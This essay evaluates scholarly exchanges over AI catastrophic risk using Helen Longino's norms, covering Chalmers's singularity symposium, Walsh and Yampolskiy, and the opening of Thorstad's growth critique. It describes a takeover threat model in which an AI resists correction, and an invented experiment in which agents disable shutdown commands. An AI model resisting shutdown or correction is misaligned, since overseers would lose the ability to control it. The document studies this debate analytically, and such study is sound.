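# Published exchanges between academic AI risk skeptics and safety researchers

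## The standards for judging a scholarly exchange

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause harm on the scale of a global disaster. The most serious form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. The most common argument is that developers will one day build such a system but fail to give it exactly the goals they intended. The system would then have reason to stop people from correcting it, and it would succeed because it outmatches them.

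Safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. They work at universities, independent institutes and AI companies. An AI risk skeptic is an academic who argues in print that catastrophe from advanced AI is improbable, or that the case for expecting it is weak. The term does not imply error or bad faith, and a skeptic may well think that AI already does serious harm. For example, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions behind forecasts of superintelligence. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as earlier technologies did. Safety researchers have published replies to both positions.

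Legislators and journalists deciding whom to believe usually cannot judge the arguments themselves, which depend on the mathematics of growth, rational choice theory and the behaviour of trained networks. Credentials help little, since there are professors on both sides. It is easier to see how the two sides treat each other's arguments. An outsider can compare two texts in an afternoon to check whether a reply states an objection as the critic made it. Judging whether the reply defeats the objection is harder, and the outsider may not be able to do it. Still, if a field's members misstate their critics or never answer them, outsiders have little reason to trust what the field agrees on.

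Scholars might do better in this respect than people who argue on forums, in magazines, on social media or on stage. Testing this requires a standard of good exchange that does not depend on who is right about AI.

### Longino's four norms

The philosopher of science Helen Longino developed an influential standard for judging scholarly exchanges in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). Her account begins with a gap between data and theory. She points out in the 1996 essay that data can consist of correlations while hypotheses assert causes, so no formal rule leads from one to the other. Background assumptions bridge the gap, and people with different assumptions can take the same data as evidence for different hypotheses.

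In an invented case, a safety researcher, Reyes, puts 100 AI agents to work in a simulated office and sends each one a shutdown command. Thirty disable the command, and Reyes concludes that capable agents tend to resist shutdown. A philosopher, Holm, notices that every agent had instructions to finish its task whatever happened, and concludes from the same thirty cases that agents tend to obey their instructions. Both have the count right, but Reyes assumes that the agents would have behaved the same way without those instructions, while Holm assumes that they would not.

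Reyes may never have noticed making an assumption. Someone who does not share it is better placed to see it, so Longino thinks criticism is necessary to science as well as useful. *Subconscious value influences on science* summarises another claim from her 1990 book, that background assumptions unavoidably carry social and moral values, so no scientist can reach objectivity simply by keeping values out of her own reasoning. On this view, called social objectivity, objectivity belongs to communities to the degree that they allow effective criticism. A discussion contributes to objectivity only if the parties act as checks on one another, and not if it merely spreads one outlook to everyone else.

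Longino names four norms that a community must meet. The first is to have publicly recognised venues for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. Dutilh Novaes and Dede (2025), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism for Busy People*, report that in *The Fate of Knowledge* she places this criticism in the same journals and conferences that carry original research, and wants the community to value it as highly. She concedes that science often falls short, because journals have little space, commerce makes information private and scientists think of research as producing positive results. Applied to a single exchange, the norm requires a venue open to both sides. A journal that prints a critique and offers the author equal space to reply meets it easily. A magazine that commissions one essay and no answer does not, and neither does a company that announces a safety finding but keeps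 the data private.

Longino calls the community's response to criticism "uptake". She wrote in 1996 that tolerating dissent is not enough, and that beliefs and theories must change over time in response to it. Her 2002 book, as quoted by Dutilh Novaes and Dede, counts accepting a different belief, modifying an old one, and developing new data, reasons or arguments as change. A good defence of the original claim is therefore uptake too. Dissenters must also respond to rebuttals and revise their criticism when a rebuttal is compelling. By this standard, the question for an exchange is whether the reply stated the criticism correctly, because a reply to something the critic never said is not uptake.

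Critics also need public standards to appeal to. Under these standards, members of a community must attend to criticism that bears on their aims but need not attend to the rest. In the 1996 essay, Longino gives reasons to doubt that scholars automatically share such standards. She compares the five virtues that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn found in good theories (accuracy, consistency, simplicity, breadth of scope and fruitfulness) with a list drawn from feminist writing on science, which includes novelty and a readiness to recognise many kinds of entity. Only accuracy, in the sense of agreement with observation, appears on both lists. The lists also conflict, since Kuhn's favours theories that fit what other fields already accept and the feminist list favours theories that break with it.

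Something similar can happen over AI. A scholar who values consistency with accepted economics will distrust a forecast of sudden transformation, and a scholar who thinks AI is unprecedented will distrust the economics. Agreement with observation is the only test both would accept, but it is hard to apply to systems that nobody has built yet. This makes it hard to meet the standard that both sides accept a common test, so an exchange deserves credit if the two sides name one in advance.

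The wording of the last norm changed over the years. In the 1990 passage that Steel and colleagues quote in *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*, intellectual authority "must be shared equally among qualified practitioners". Under the 1996 version, consensus must not rest on political or economic power or on the exclusion of dissenters, but nobody need grant every individual equal authority on every matter. By 2002 the norm is called tempered equality, and people are to weigh arguments on their merit, allowing for expertise but not for power or status. Dutilh Novaes and Dede find that Longino leaves the tempering underspecified. They also report an objection from Steel and colleagues, who cite evidence that people examine information more carefully when it comes from a group that looks diverse, so the speaker's identity does affect how well criticism works. That is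 evidence against a norm under which only content matters, but we can still ask whether status decided who received an answer. Something has gone wrong if a famous critic's weak objection draws a reply and a student's strong one draws none, even if identity affects how carefully people listen.

### A scale for uptake

Three of the four questions have answers close to yes or no. The fourth, uptake, is a matter of degree, and a four-step scale is enough to record it.

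| Step | What the criticised side has published |
|---|---|
| Ignored | Nothing that mentions the criticism |
| Acknowledged | A citation, a summary or a statement of disagreement, with no argument against the criticism |
| Answered | A correct statement of the criticism, with reasons or evidence against it |
| Claim changed | A withdrawal, a narrower claim or a revised estimate that the author traces to the criticism |

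The scale applies to each criticism separately, since a reply may answer one objection well and ignore others. A reply to a distorted version of the criticism rates no higher than "acknowledged". A concession does not count as a changed claim if the author disregards it in later work.

"Claim changed" is the furthest step, though not always the right one. An author should answer a bad objection and keep the claim. Over many exchanges, however, some objections are likely to be good, and a community in which nobody ever revises anything fails Longino's norm even if every reply is courteous and exact.

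The length of an exchange should be counted separately, in turns. A turn is a published contribution that answers an earlier one, so the original paper is usually not a turn, the critique of it is the first, and the author's reply is the second. Reciprocal engagement takes at least three turns, because each side must answer the other's actual arguments and the first critic must also answer the reply. Many published disputes end after two, so the reader can't tell whether the critic found the reply convincing.

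Suppose Holm publishes the objection about the instructions in the journal that published Reyes's paper. Reyes reruns the experiment without the instruction, and this time 12 of 100 agents disable the shutdown command. In the same journal, Reyes restates Holm's point accurately, withdraws the claim that capable agents tend to resist shutdown, and claims instead that a minority do so without any instruction to carry on. Holm replies, accepting the new figure but objecting that training had rewarded these agents for finishing tasks, so they may have learned to carry on without being told. The venue was open to both, both accepted the second experiment as a test, uptake reached "claim changed", and the exchange ran to three turns, with the critic answering the reply.

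With small changes, this exchange would do worse on these standards. If Reyes had written only that Holm refuses to believe machines can be dangerous, the number of turns could have been the same, but uptake would have stopped at "acknowledged". If a graduate student had raised the point about the instructions a year earlier, in an equally public place, and received no response until Professor Holm repeated it, the exchange would fail on equality, even though it would look exemplary to anyone who read only the journal.

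### Objections to the yardstick

Longino wrote her norms for communities. Dutilh Novaes and Dede quote her describing them as "features of an idealized epistemic community", which real communities satisfy to varying degrees. Applying them to two authors and three papers therefore needs justification.

The best argument for judging single exchanges is that a community's responsiveness to critics consists only of particular responses. Longino's duty of uptake also applies to individuals, since it binds dissenters. Dutilh Novaes and Dede, for purposes of their own, model argument as a kind of trade in which people take on some burden and risk to give and receive evidence, objections and justifications, which makes the single exchange a natural thing to examine.

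This defence has limits. Someone other than the target may answer a criticism, perhaps years later, so an author's silence does not prove that the field failed to respond, and a fair score has to count replies from anyone on the criticised side. A list of exchanges also leaves out criticisms that nobody answered, so a field could score well on the famous disputes while ignoring most of its critics.

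Other philosophers doubt that critical discussion is as beneficial as Longino expects. Miriam Solomon, whose objection Dutilh Novaes and Dede set out at length, observes that criticism frequently entrenches people in their existing positions, and that discussion exposes them to peer pressure and the influence of authority. She thinks dissent is more fruitful without deliberation, just as a crowd's independent guesses can average out to a good estimate. Kevin Zollman's computer simulations similarly suggest that scientific communities whose members communicate extensively may do worse at finding the truth than those whose members communicate less. If Solomon is right, heavy engagement between skeptics and safety researchers might make their collective judgement less reliable, and a scale of uptake cannot rule this out. But Solomon also complains that Longino never shows her norms at work in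 particular cases, which is a reason to score individual exchanges.

Longino says that no belief can be immune to criticism, but Justin Biddle objects that no one has the time to remain open to everything. Dutilh Novaes and Dede agree that answering critics takes time that a scholar could use for research, and conclude that any large community needs ways to divide the work and to filter what reaches its members. Saying that a criticism was ignored is therefore a reproach only if the criticism deserved an answer.

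Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, asks which criticism deserves a response and finds two conflicting principles in Longino. The first is that a community owes a response only to criticism that is relevant to its own goals. The second is that the goals themselves must be open to criticism, and the community must defend or revise them. Lari applies both to a complaint by some feminist economists that mainstream economics pursues too narrow a range of knowledge. Julie Nelson made the complaint in 1995 in a leading journal of the American Economic Association, but Lari found hardly any references to her paper in mainstream economics journals. Under the first principle, economists did nothing wrong, since the critics would have distracted them from their goals, but under the second, they neglected their duty to defend or revise those goals.

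Lari's solution is to separate two levels of discussion. When scholars argue about whether a method serves a given goal, criticism has to be relevant to that goal. When they argue about whether the goal is worth pursuing, that requirement would be circular, and criticism deserves consideration if it appeals to what people reasonably expect of science as a whole. In the AI dispute, the objection that a forecast extrapolates from bad data concerns methods, while the objection that researchers should study the present harms of AI instead of human extinction concerns goals. A safety researcher cannot answer the second objection by saying that the field studies extinction. An adequate answer would argue about value, or about which field is best placed to do which work. Mainstream economists have published many statements of what economics is for, but Lari does not accept them as responses, because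 they express disagreement without arguing against the critics. On the scale above, they rate no higher than "acknowledged".

Borgerson (2009), in *Amending and Defending Critical Contextual Empiricism*, keeps Longino's norm of responsiveness and rewrites the other three. She has medical research in mind, where communities can appear to satisfy Longino's norms while particular interests compromise the results. Under Borgerson's version, venues must be accessible to the public, authors must disclose all relevant information, including competing interests, and anyone who wants a claim recognised as knowledge must submit it to scrutiny. Outsiders may join a debate if they share at least one standard with the community. She replaces equal authority with a duty to cultivate diverse perspectives, especially those of strong dissenters. Her disclosure rule should be part of any assessment of writing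 about AI, because a safety researcher may work for an AI company and a skeptic may have a consultancy or a book to sell.

The rule about one shared standard is more doubtful. Rolin (2021), in *Tensions Among Ideals*, argues that there is a tradeoff between diversity and shared standards. Requiring more standards shuts out more critics, but if a community requires too few, its members can no longer agree on what would count as a satisfactory response. Requiring only one lets nearly everybody in, and two scholars who share only a respect for valid logic could exchange papers for years without settling anything about AI.

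Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín ask whether scientists must answer every dissenter. Dissent about climate change and evolution has confused the public, delayed policy and taken up researchers' time. Philosophers have proposed that a dissenter deserves engagement only if she responds to criticism of her views and shares some standards with her opponents. Intemann and de Melo-Martín argue that neither condition is adequate. The first fails partly because someone must judge whether a dissenter has responded, and each side in a bitter dispute thinks the other has ignored its replies. The second fails because people who share a standard may still disagree about whether someone has violated it, as when one group sees a signal where the other sees noise.

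Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, accepts much of this but offers other tests. He argues that dissent is inappropriate if it comes out of a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unjustly, or rests on thresholds of evidence outside any workable range. One of his examples of bad thresholds is a trial of genetically modified corn. Almost all the ladybugs that ate the corn had died after eight days. In the next experiment the researcher, who worked for the industry, stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. Nash, in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, goes further and argues that acting against problematic dissent is sometimes the best course, because leaving it alone has dangers too. Aird (2025), in *On the Perils of Engaging*, points out that answering a challenger can also create risks for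 third parties who look on.

These arguments developed in debates over tobacco, vaccines, HIV and the climate, where the dissenters faced a settled body of evidence. Neither AI risk skeptics nor safety researchers can treat the other group as dissenters from an established science. Miller's test of fairness illustrates the difficulty. Everyone would suffer a catastrophe if the skeptics are wrong, or needless restrictions and lost benefits if the safety researchers are. Miller foresees disputes in which the parties disagree about the risks themselves, and advises following whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, but the two sides disagree about which view of AI that is. Until that is settled, either side has a weak excuse for silence if it says only that the other is not worth answering, although nobody has to answer the same objection forever. Lari sensibly adds that critics should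 not keep repeating a point after an adequate response.

A last objection is about where the norms come from. Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, argues that Longino's account rests on a form of political liberalism, and that philosophers who prescribe rules for knowledge are also deciding who gets to speak. This seems right, so a reader who sees no value in open criticism among equals will not care how an exchange scores.

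A good score also doesn't show who is right. Lari makes the same point about single criticisms, which can be relevant enough to deserve a response without being sound. Over three turns, Reyes restated Holm's objection, ran a fair test and narrowed the claim. But if a software fault had disabled the shutdown command in those 12 agents, the new claim would have no evidence to support it. A failure to reply doesn't show that a scholar is wrong about AI either, since they may have been too busy.

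## Early journal exchanges: Chalmers's symposium and Walsh against Yampolskiy

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion." He reasoned that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design an even better one. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence this way, at an accelerating rate, until it far surpasses humans. For decades people discussed the idea mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside universities.

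The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) presented Good's argument in *The Singularity*, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He wrote it out as premises and a conclusion, so that opponents would have to say which premise they denied and readers could see what that denial committed the opponents to.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then gives three premises:

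- *Equivalence*: there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
- *Extension*: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- *Amplification*: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

If all three hold, there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity.

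Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that simulation would be AI. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it much faster. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

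The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. A method is extendible if they can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, Chalmers notes, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, since researchers could go on improving the algorithms. Chalmers expects that if emulation came first, it would help researchers find an extendible method.

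The amplification premise is Good's argument in mathematical form. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ system, AI₀ its creator, and δ the amount by which AI₁ exceeds AI₀ in intelligence. If every system in the series can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, the series continues for as long as nothing interferes. If δ is a ratio, the systems eventually pass any multiple of human intelligence. With a gain of 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

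The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the argument's most crucial assumption and says that denying it may be an opponent's most promising move. If a 10% gain in one generation leads to a gain of only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

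Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis briefly, observing that small differences in ability between people can produce large differences in what they design. He compares Alan Turing, who gave the world the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. But the thesis is about the ability to design systems that are themselves better designers, and Turing's computers did not go on to design better computers. The comparison supports the weaker claim that a small difference in ability can make a disproportionately large difference to some product.

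Chalmers also anticipates two doubts about measurement. Any growth curve can be made to look flat on a logarithmic scale, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence. For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, he restates the argument without the concept of intelligence. The argument then needs only one ability that can be used to increase itself, perhaps programming, and another ability people care about that rises with it. He thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational, because people or machines may choose not to build more capable successors.

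### Twenty-six commentaries and a reply

The journal published 26 commentaries on the article in special issues put together by Uziel Awret, and Chalmers responded in 2012 with *The Singularity: A Reply*. By his count, the contributors included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, an economist, a physicist and a neuroscientist. He classed four commentaries as endorsing the singularity, about eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly skeptical and about seven as rejecting it outright. Most of the skeptics disputed the intelligence explosion itself rather than its dangers. Their doubts still bear on the risk, because the usual case for catastrophe requires AI that outmatches people, and an explosion is the best-known route to it.

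Chalmers reported that only some of the commentaries engaged his article in detail. Among the seven outright skeptics, he named Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky as having done so. He wrote that the other four expressed their skepticism "without really engaging these arguments". One of the four, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, offered "reality checks" on the philosophy in *The singularity* (2012). She complained that Chalmers had not defined the singularity, although he defines it in his opening paragraph.

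Jesse Prinz, one of the mild skeptics, restated the premises fairly, except that he took Chalmers to be saying that superintelligence will not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now living, when Chalmers had offered "within centuries" as a cautious outer limit. Prinz based his objection on Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which a civilisation able to simulate minds would create so many that we are probably simulated ourselves. Prinz suggested that if a singularity is likely, superintelligent beings have probably made us and will destroy us before we can threaten them. Chalmers answered that such beings would probably run most of their simulations to gather statistics, without observing them, and would have little to fear from them.

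Prinz added that disease, weapons or environmental destruction might kill us all first. "Perhaps so, perhaps not," Chalmers replied. He was content to conclude that there will be a singularity absent defeaters such as these. This is consistent with his earlier claim but makes it less useful. Someone deciding whether to prepare for superintelligence needs to know whether it will come, and a likely defeater matters as much to that question as a false premise.

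In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, Daniel Dennett (2012) praised Chalmers's article for its clarity and fairness, then read it as a mystery story. According to Chalmers, Dennett took the article's real subject to be Chalmers's view of consciousness, and his only concrete objection to the singularity was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be too anthropocentric to capture intelligence. Chalmers replied that such a measure would still capture something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would matter. He could have given a stronger answer, because the 2010 version of his argument that does not use the notion of intelligence already avoids the problem.

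The rest of the exchange with Dennett had no bearing on whether machines will improve themselves. Dennett offered seven psychological explanations of why Chalmers rejects materialism, and attributed to him the view that presenting him with counterarguments is pointless. Chalmers called this a misquotation and said that he enjoys counterarguments. He conceded only that he should have cited Dennett's 1978 essay "Where Am I?".

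Bringsjord argued that a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. His reason was that machines at the level of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any step-by-step procedure, can never create a system that exceeds that level. Chalmers answered that AI++ need not exceed it. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all fall within the Turing level, with plenty of room left above Einstein. Bringsjord also held that humans are already beyond the level of any Turing machine. Chalmers replied that if so, nature contains processes that make this possible, and engineers could use them too. On these arguments, Chalmers was right to keep his claim.

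McDermott, an AI researcher, addressed the proportionality thesis most directly. He objected that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the series reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the argument's definition, which stipulates that every step is at least δ. This reply shows that the argument is valid, but someone who expects the gains to shrink can deny the premise that each system will be able to make a successor that much better. Chalmers allowed that this premise is open to question, but said that McDermott's formal point gave no reason to question it and that McDermott had not addressed the 2010 discussion of diminishing returns.

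McDermott also objected that no method of improving AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs extendibility only for the short step from AI to AI+. He admitted that he has no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible. As a fallback, he argued that a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog. But Chalmers had stipulated in 2010 that speed alone does not count as intelligence, so the fallback supports a different conclusion, though perhaps an equally alarming one.

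It is hard to judge how accurately Chalmers described McDermott. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012), two safety researchers who also answered McDermott, note that the journal printed a faulty draft of his commentary because of a miscommunication. They refer readers to a corrected version on his website.

Chalmers did weaken his evolutionary argument, mainly in response to Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who both work on the dangers of advanced AI. They pointed out that intelligent beings will always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion, so our existence is poor evidence that the process is easy to repeat. Chalmers had some sympathy with a principle that favours hypotheses on which there are more observers, and agreed that the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is evidence that it is not so rare. But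 he also took seriously Plotnitsky's worry that the history of evolution may be too complex to reproduce artificially. Citing both difficulties, he decided it was probably best to give the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" and to rest the equivalence premise mainly on brain emulation.

Chalmers said that this left his conclusion intact, because one sound argument for a premise is enough. However, it makes the extension premise harder to defend, a problem he does not discuss. He now relies on emulation to reach AI, but by his own account emulation is not clearly extendible, so he needs some other method to reach AI+.

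Two of the skeptics also thought the subject deserved less attention. McDermott considered environmental catastrophe and nuclear war more important, and Dennett worried more about our dependence on the internet. In Lari's terms, these are criticisms of a field's goals, and Chalmers answered them as such. He argued that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

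Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it.

### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's answers

Four years later the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) presented six objections at an AI workshop, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Walsh did not doubt that machines would overtake people, and expected it to happen in 30 or 40 years, but he denied that their intelligence would then grow exponentially and far exceed ours. He also distinguished exponential growth from hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises so that the curve approaches infinity at a finite date. The function 1/(1 − t) approaches infinity as t approaches 1, whereas 2ᵗ is finite for every t. Many believers in a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which is slower.

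Roman Yampolskiy defended the idea of an intelligence explosion against Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had written for the Chalmers symposium about how to confine dangerous AI. In his reply to Walsh, he first compares passages from his 2015 work with Walsh's objections and finds the two lists "almost identical", which he welcomes as a successful replication. He then argues against both lists.

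**Speed.** Computers are faster than brains, but Walsh says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, and that intelligence, at least in humans, also depends on years of experience and training. Yampolskiy responds that nobody has run the experiment. He says that trainers have taught animals some sign language and arithmetic, that people missing most of their brain can have nearly normal abilities, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess. He adds that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow for live speech recognition but could do it if it ran faster. These replies don't answer Walsh's objection, because training is one of the things he said speed cannot replace, and a faster Intel chip could recognise speech only because people had already written the program.

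*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a better answer. It covers Walsh's objections briefly, calls them "far from conclusive" and refers to Yampolskiy's reply. It suggests that an AI might surpass people through more powerful mental representations, a difference in quality rather than speed. The review thus accepts Walsh's point about speed but denies that an intelligence explosion depends on speed alone.

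**The human threshold.** Walsh sees no reason why human intelligence should be the tipping point for runaway growth. He asks whether the threshold would be average intelligence or that of the smartest person ever, and says that defenders of the idea assume what they need to prove, namely that people are clever enough to start the process. Yampolskiy appeals to the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. He concludes that human intelligence is special because it is equivalent to a universal machine. This answer also fails, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory is a universal machine too, and laptops have not begun to redesign themselves. Being able to compute everything computable does not make a system good at AI research.

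Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that being able to do a task differs from being able to get better at it. He quotes Chalmers's claim that if we produce AI by machine learning, we will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm, and asks why that should be likely. Progress on these algorithms had been neither fast nor easy. As of 2016, deep learning had transformed speech recognition but had not improved deep learning itself, and people still found it much easier to learn a task than to learn how to learn.

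Yampolskiy says that a superintelligent system is by definition better than people in every field, including AI research, and so would improve its successors if improvement were possible. He concedes that this possibility is speculative and calls the objection "probably the strongest" of the six. His definition does imply that a superintelligence would be a better AI researcher than we are. But it doesn't establish how a human-level system would become superintelligent, or how much a better researcher would gain with each step, and Walsh doubts both.

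**Diminishing returns.** Walsh observes that AI research tends to make the easiest gains first, so a system might improve itself forever and still stay below a ceiling. He says that if each improvement is half the size of the one before, the system never more than doubles its intelligence, which assumes that the first improvement adds half of the original intelligence. Yampolskiy correctly replies that shrinking gains do not imply a ceiling, since the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, grows without limit even though its terms shrink.

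But the harmonic series grows extremely slowly. If a system's intelligence followed it, reaching ten times the starting level would take 12,367 generations, and reaching a hundred times would take more than 10⁴³. Walsh had denied runaway growth, and this curve is an example of what he predicted. Yampolskiy also suggests that the system's discoveries might become more powerful as it improves. He calls this "just as possible" as diminishing returns but gives no reason for equal odds. He leaves out the other half of Walsh's objection, the "complexity brake", an idea borrowed from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that the problems themselves may get harder faster than the system gets smarter.

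**Limits of intelligence.** Physics limits any thinking machine, and Walsh sees little reason to assume that those limits are far above human intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that they may be so remote that they make no practical difference. This is an adequate reply about physical limits, because Walsh himself grants that machines probably have higher ones than brains. Chalmers had made the stronger point in 2010 that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the maximum possible intelligence. Yampolskiy also suggests that the constants of physics might change quickly enough to keep ahead of the machine, but this adds little to his argument. He does not discuss Walsh's idea that intelligence may also have limits that emerge from complexity, like the limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships in human social groups.

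**Computational complexity.** A conventional computer cannot solve undecidable problems, however powerful it is, and Walsh expects even a superhuman system to handle some other problems badly. Yampolskiy replies that a system does not have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, and that solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty. This answers the objection, and Chalmers had made a similar reply to Bringsjord, as had Muehlhauser and Salamon to McDermott. Yampolskiy weakens his reply slightly by suggesting that quantum computers would escape most such limits. Undecidable problems are undecidable for quantum computers too.

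Of the six answers, the one on complexity succeeds and the one on limits largely does. The answers on diminishing returns and on improving the improver meet part of the objection, and the other two fail. No published reply by Walsh has been found. Walsh (2017) republished the paper in *AI Magazine* that autumn, some months after Yampolskiy had posted his answer online. The new version is almost unchanged and does not cite Yampolskiy. Walsh cut a sentence saying that people use only a fraction of their brains, but kept the suggestion that machines too might only ever use a fraction of their capabilities. The magazine may have accepted the text before the answer appeared, but Walsh probably knew that it was coming, because Yampolskiy thanks him for "encouraging and supporting" the work.

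### The two formats on Longino's norms

The symposium was a very good venue for the debate. Supporters and skeptics appeared in the journal that had published the original article, and the editor secured a reply from Chalmers, so even critics who had barely read him got a response. Answering everyone meant that the responses were short. Chalmers covered 26 commentaries, on subjects from quantum gravity to personal identity, in about two dozen pages, and gave Dennett's objection about measuring intelligence a single paragraph.

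Yampolskiy had to find his own venue for a reply, and in 2018 he published it in a different journal, *Information*. It appeared in a special issue that Logan and Braga later reprinted as a book, *AI and the Singularity* (2020). They had asked for papers supporting or criticising their own article, which argued that the idea of the singularity rests on a false premise. To their credit, they published Yampolskiy, who leans towards the opposite view. But readers who found Walsh's article in *AI Magazine* could not learn from the magazine that anyone had replied.

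On the uptake scale, Chalmers's replies to Prinz, Dennett, Bringsjord and McDermott rate as "answered", though the McDermott rating is somewhat doubtful because of the faulty draft. His reply on evolution rates as "claim changed", if giving an argument less weight counts as revising an estimate. Yampolskiy's replies to the six objections all rate as "answered" because he quotes Walsh accurately and gives reasons, but he ignored the complexity brake. His bad answer about dogs gets the same rating as his good one about undecidable problems.

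Neither exchange had a test that both sides accepted. Chalmers came closest, because he told his opponents in advance which premises they would have to deny and what kinds of obstacle would count against him. This gave both sides a shared standard of argument but no shared measurement. Walsh said only that intelligence would have to grow exponentially on "an appropriate and reasonable scale". Yampolskiy proposed only one experiment, which required an accurately simulated digital dog, and nobody knows how to build one.

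The evidence on tempered equality is mixed. Good's argument had circulated outside universities for decades before an article by Chalmers, a famous philosopher, drew 26 commentaries, and Chalmers says that others had discussed his main themes many times. But within the symposium, status seems to have had little effect. Dennett's commentary changed nothing, although he was the best-known critic. Shulman, who worked at an independent institute, helped to change the role of a central argument. He and McDermott had also commented on the article before it was published, an opportunity most critics don't get. Walsh and Yampolskiy were both established computer scientists, and nothing suggests that rank affected how they treated each other.

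Both exchanges stopped at two turns. Chalmers concluded that most arguments against a singularity "seem to have straightforward replies", and the commentators had no further round in the symposium to say whether he had satisfied them. Commissioning guaranteed every critic one reply, but it did not guarantee the third turn that reciprocal engagement requires. Walsh could have answered Yampolskiy anywhere, but did not. No one in either exchange examined the proportionality thesis at length, although Walsh's point about diminishing returns amounts to an attack on it. Thorstad later challenged the growth assumptions directly in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

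## Thorstad's growth argument against the singularity and the replies

Chalmers's commentators had said little about the proportionality thesis. David Thorstad examined it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which *Philosophical Studies* published online in May 2024. Earlier skeptics had mostly argued that general intelligence is a confused idea, or that machines will not reach the human level any time soon. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that the idea makes sense and that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes how fast their intelligence would grow after that.

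### The claim under attack

Thorstad attacks a version of the singularity hypothesis in which machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history, after which machines far more intelligent than people control humanity's fate. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two of the writers he cites, set the minimum for that intelligence at 100 to 1,000 times the human level.

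Exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most people who model an intelligence explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising.

The singularity hypothesis also requires the growth to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and some economic models describe that rise as exponential or even hyperbolic. A 1960 model projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that even accelerating progress in AI today would not establish the hypothesis, because its defenders have to show that the pace will hold while intelligence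 grows by several orders of magnitude.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad's first reason is that the claim of sustained hyperbolic growth carries a heavy burden of proof. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone considers the evidence for it, and he thinks this one qualifies. Its defenders therefore need strong evidence that such growth will happen, not just that physics allows it or that a few considerations favour it.

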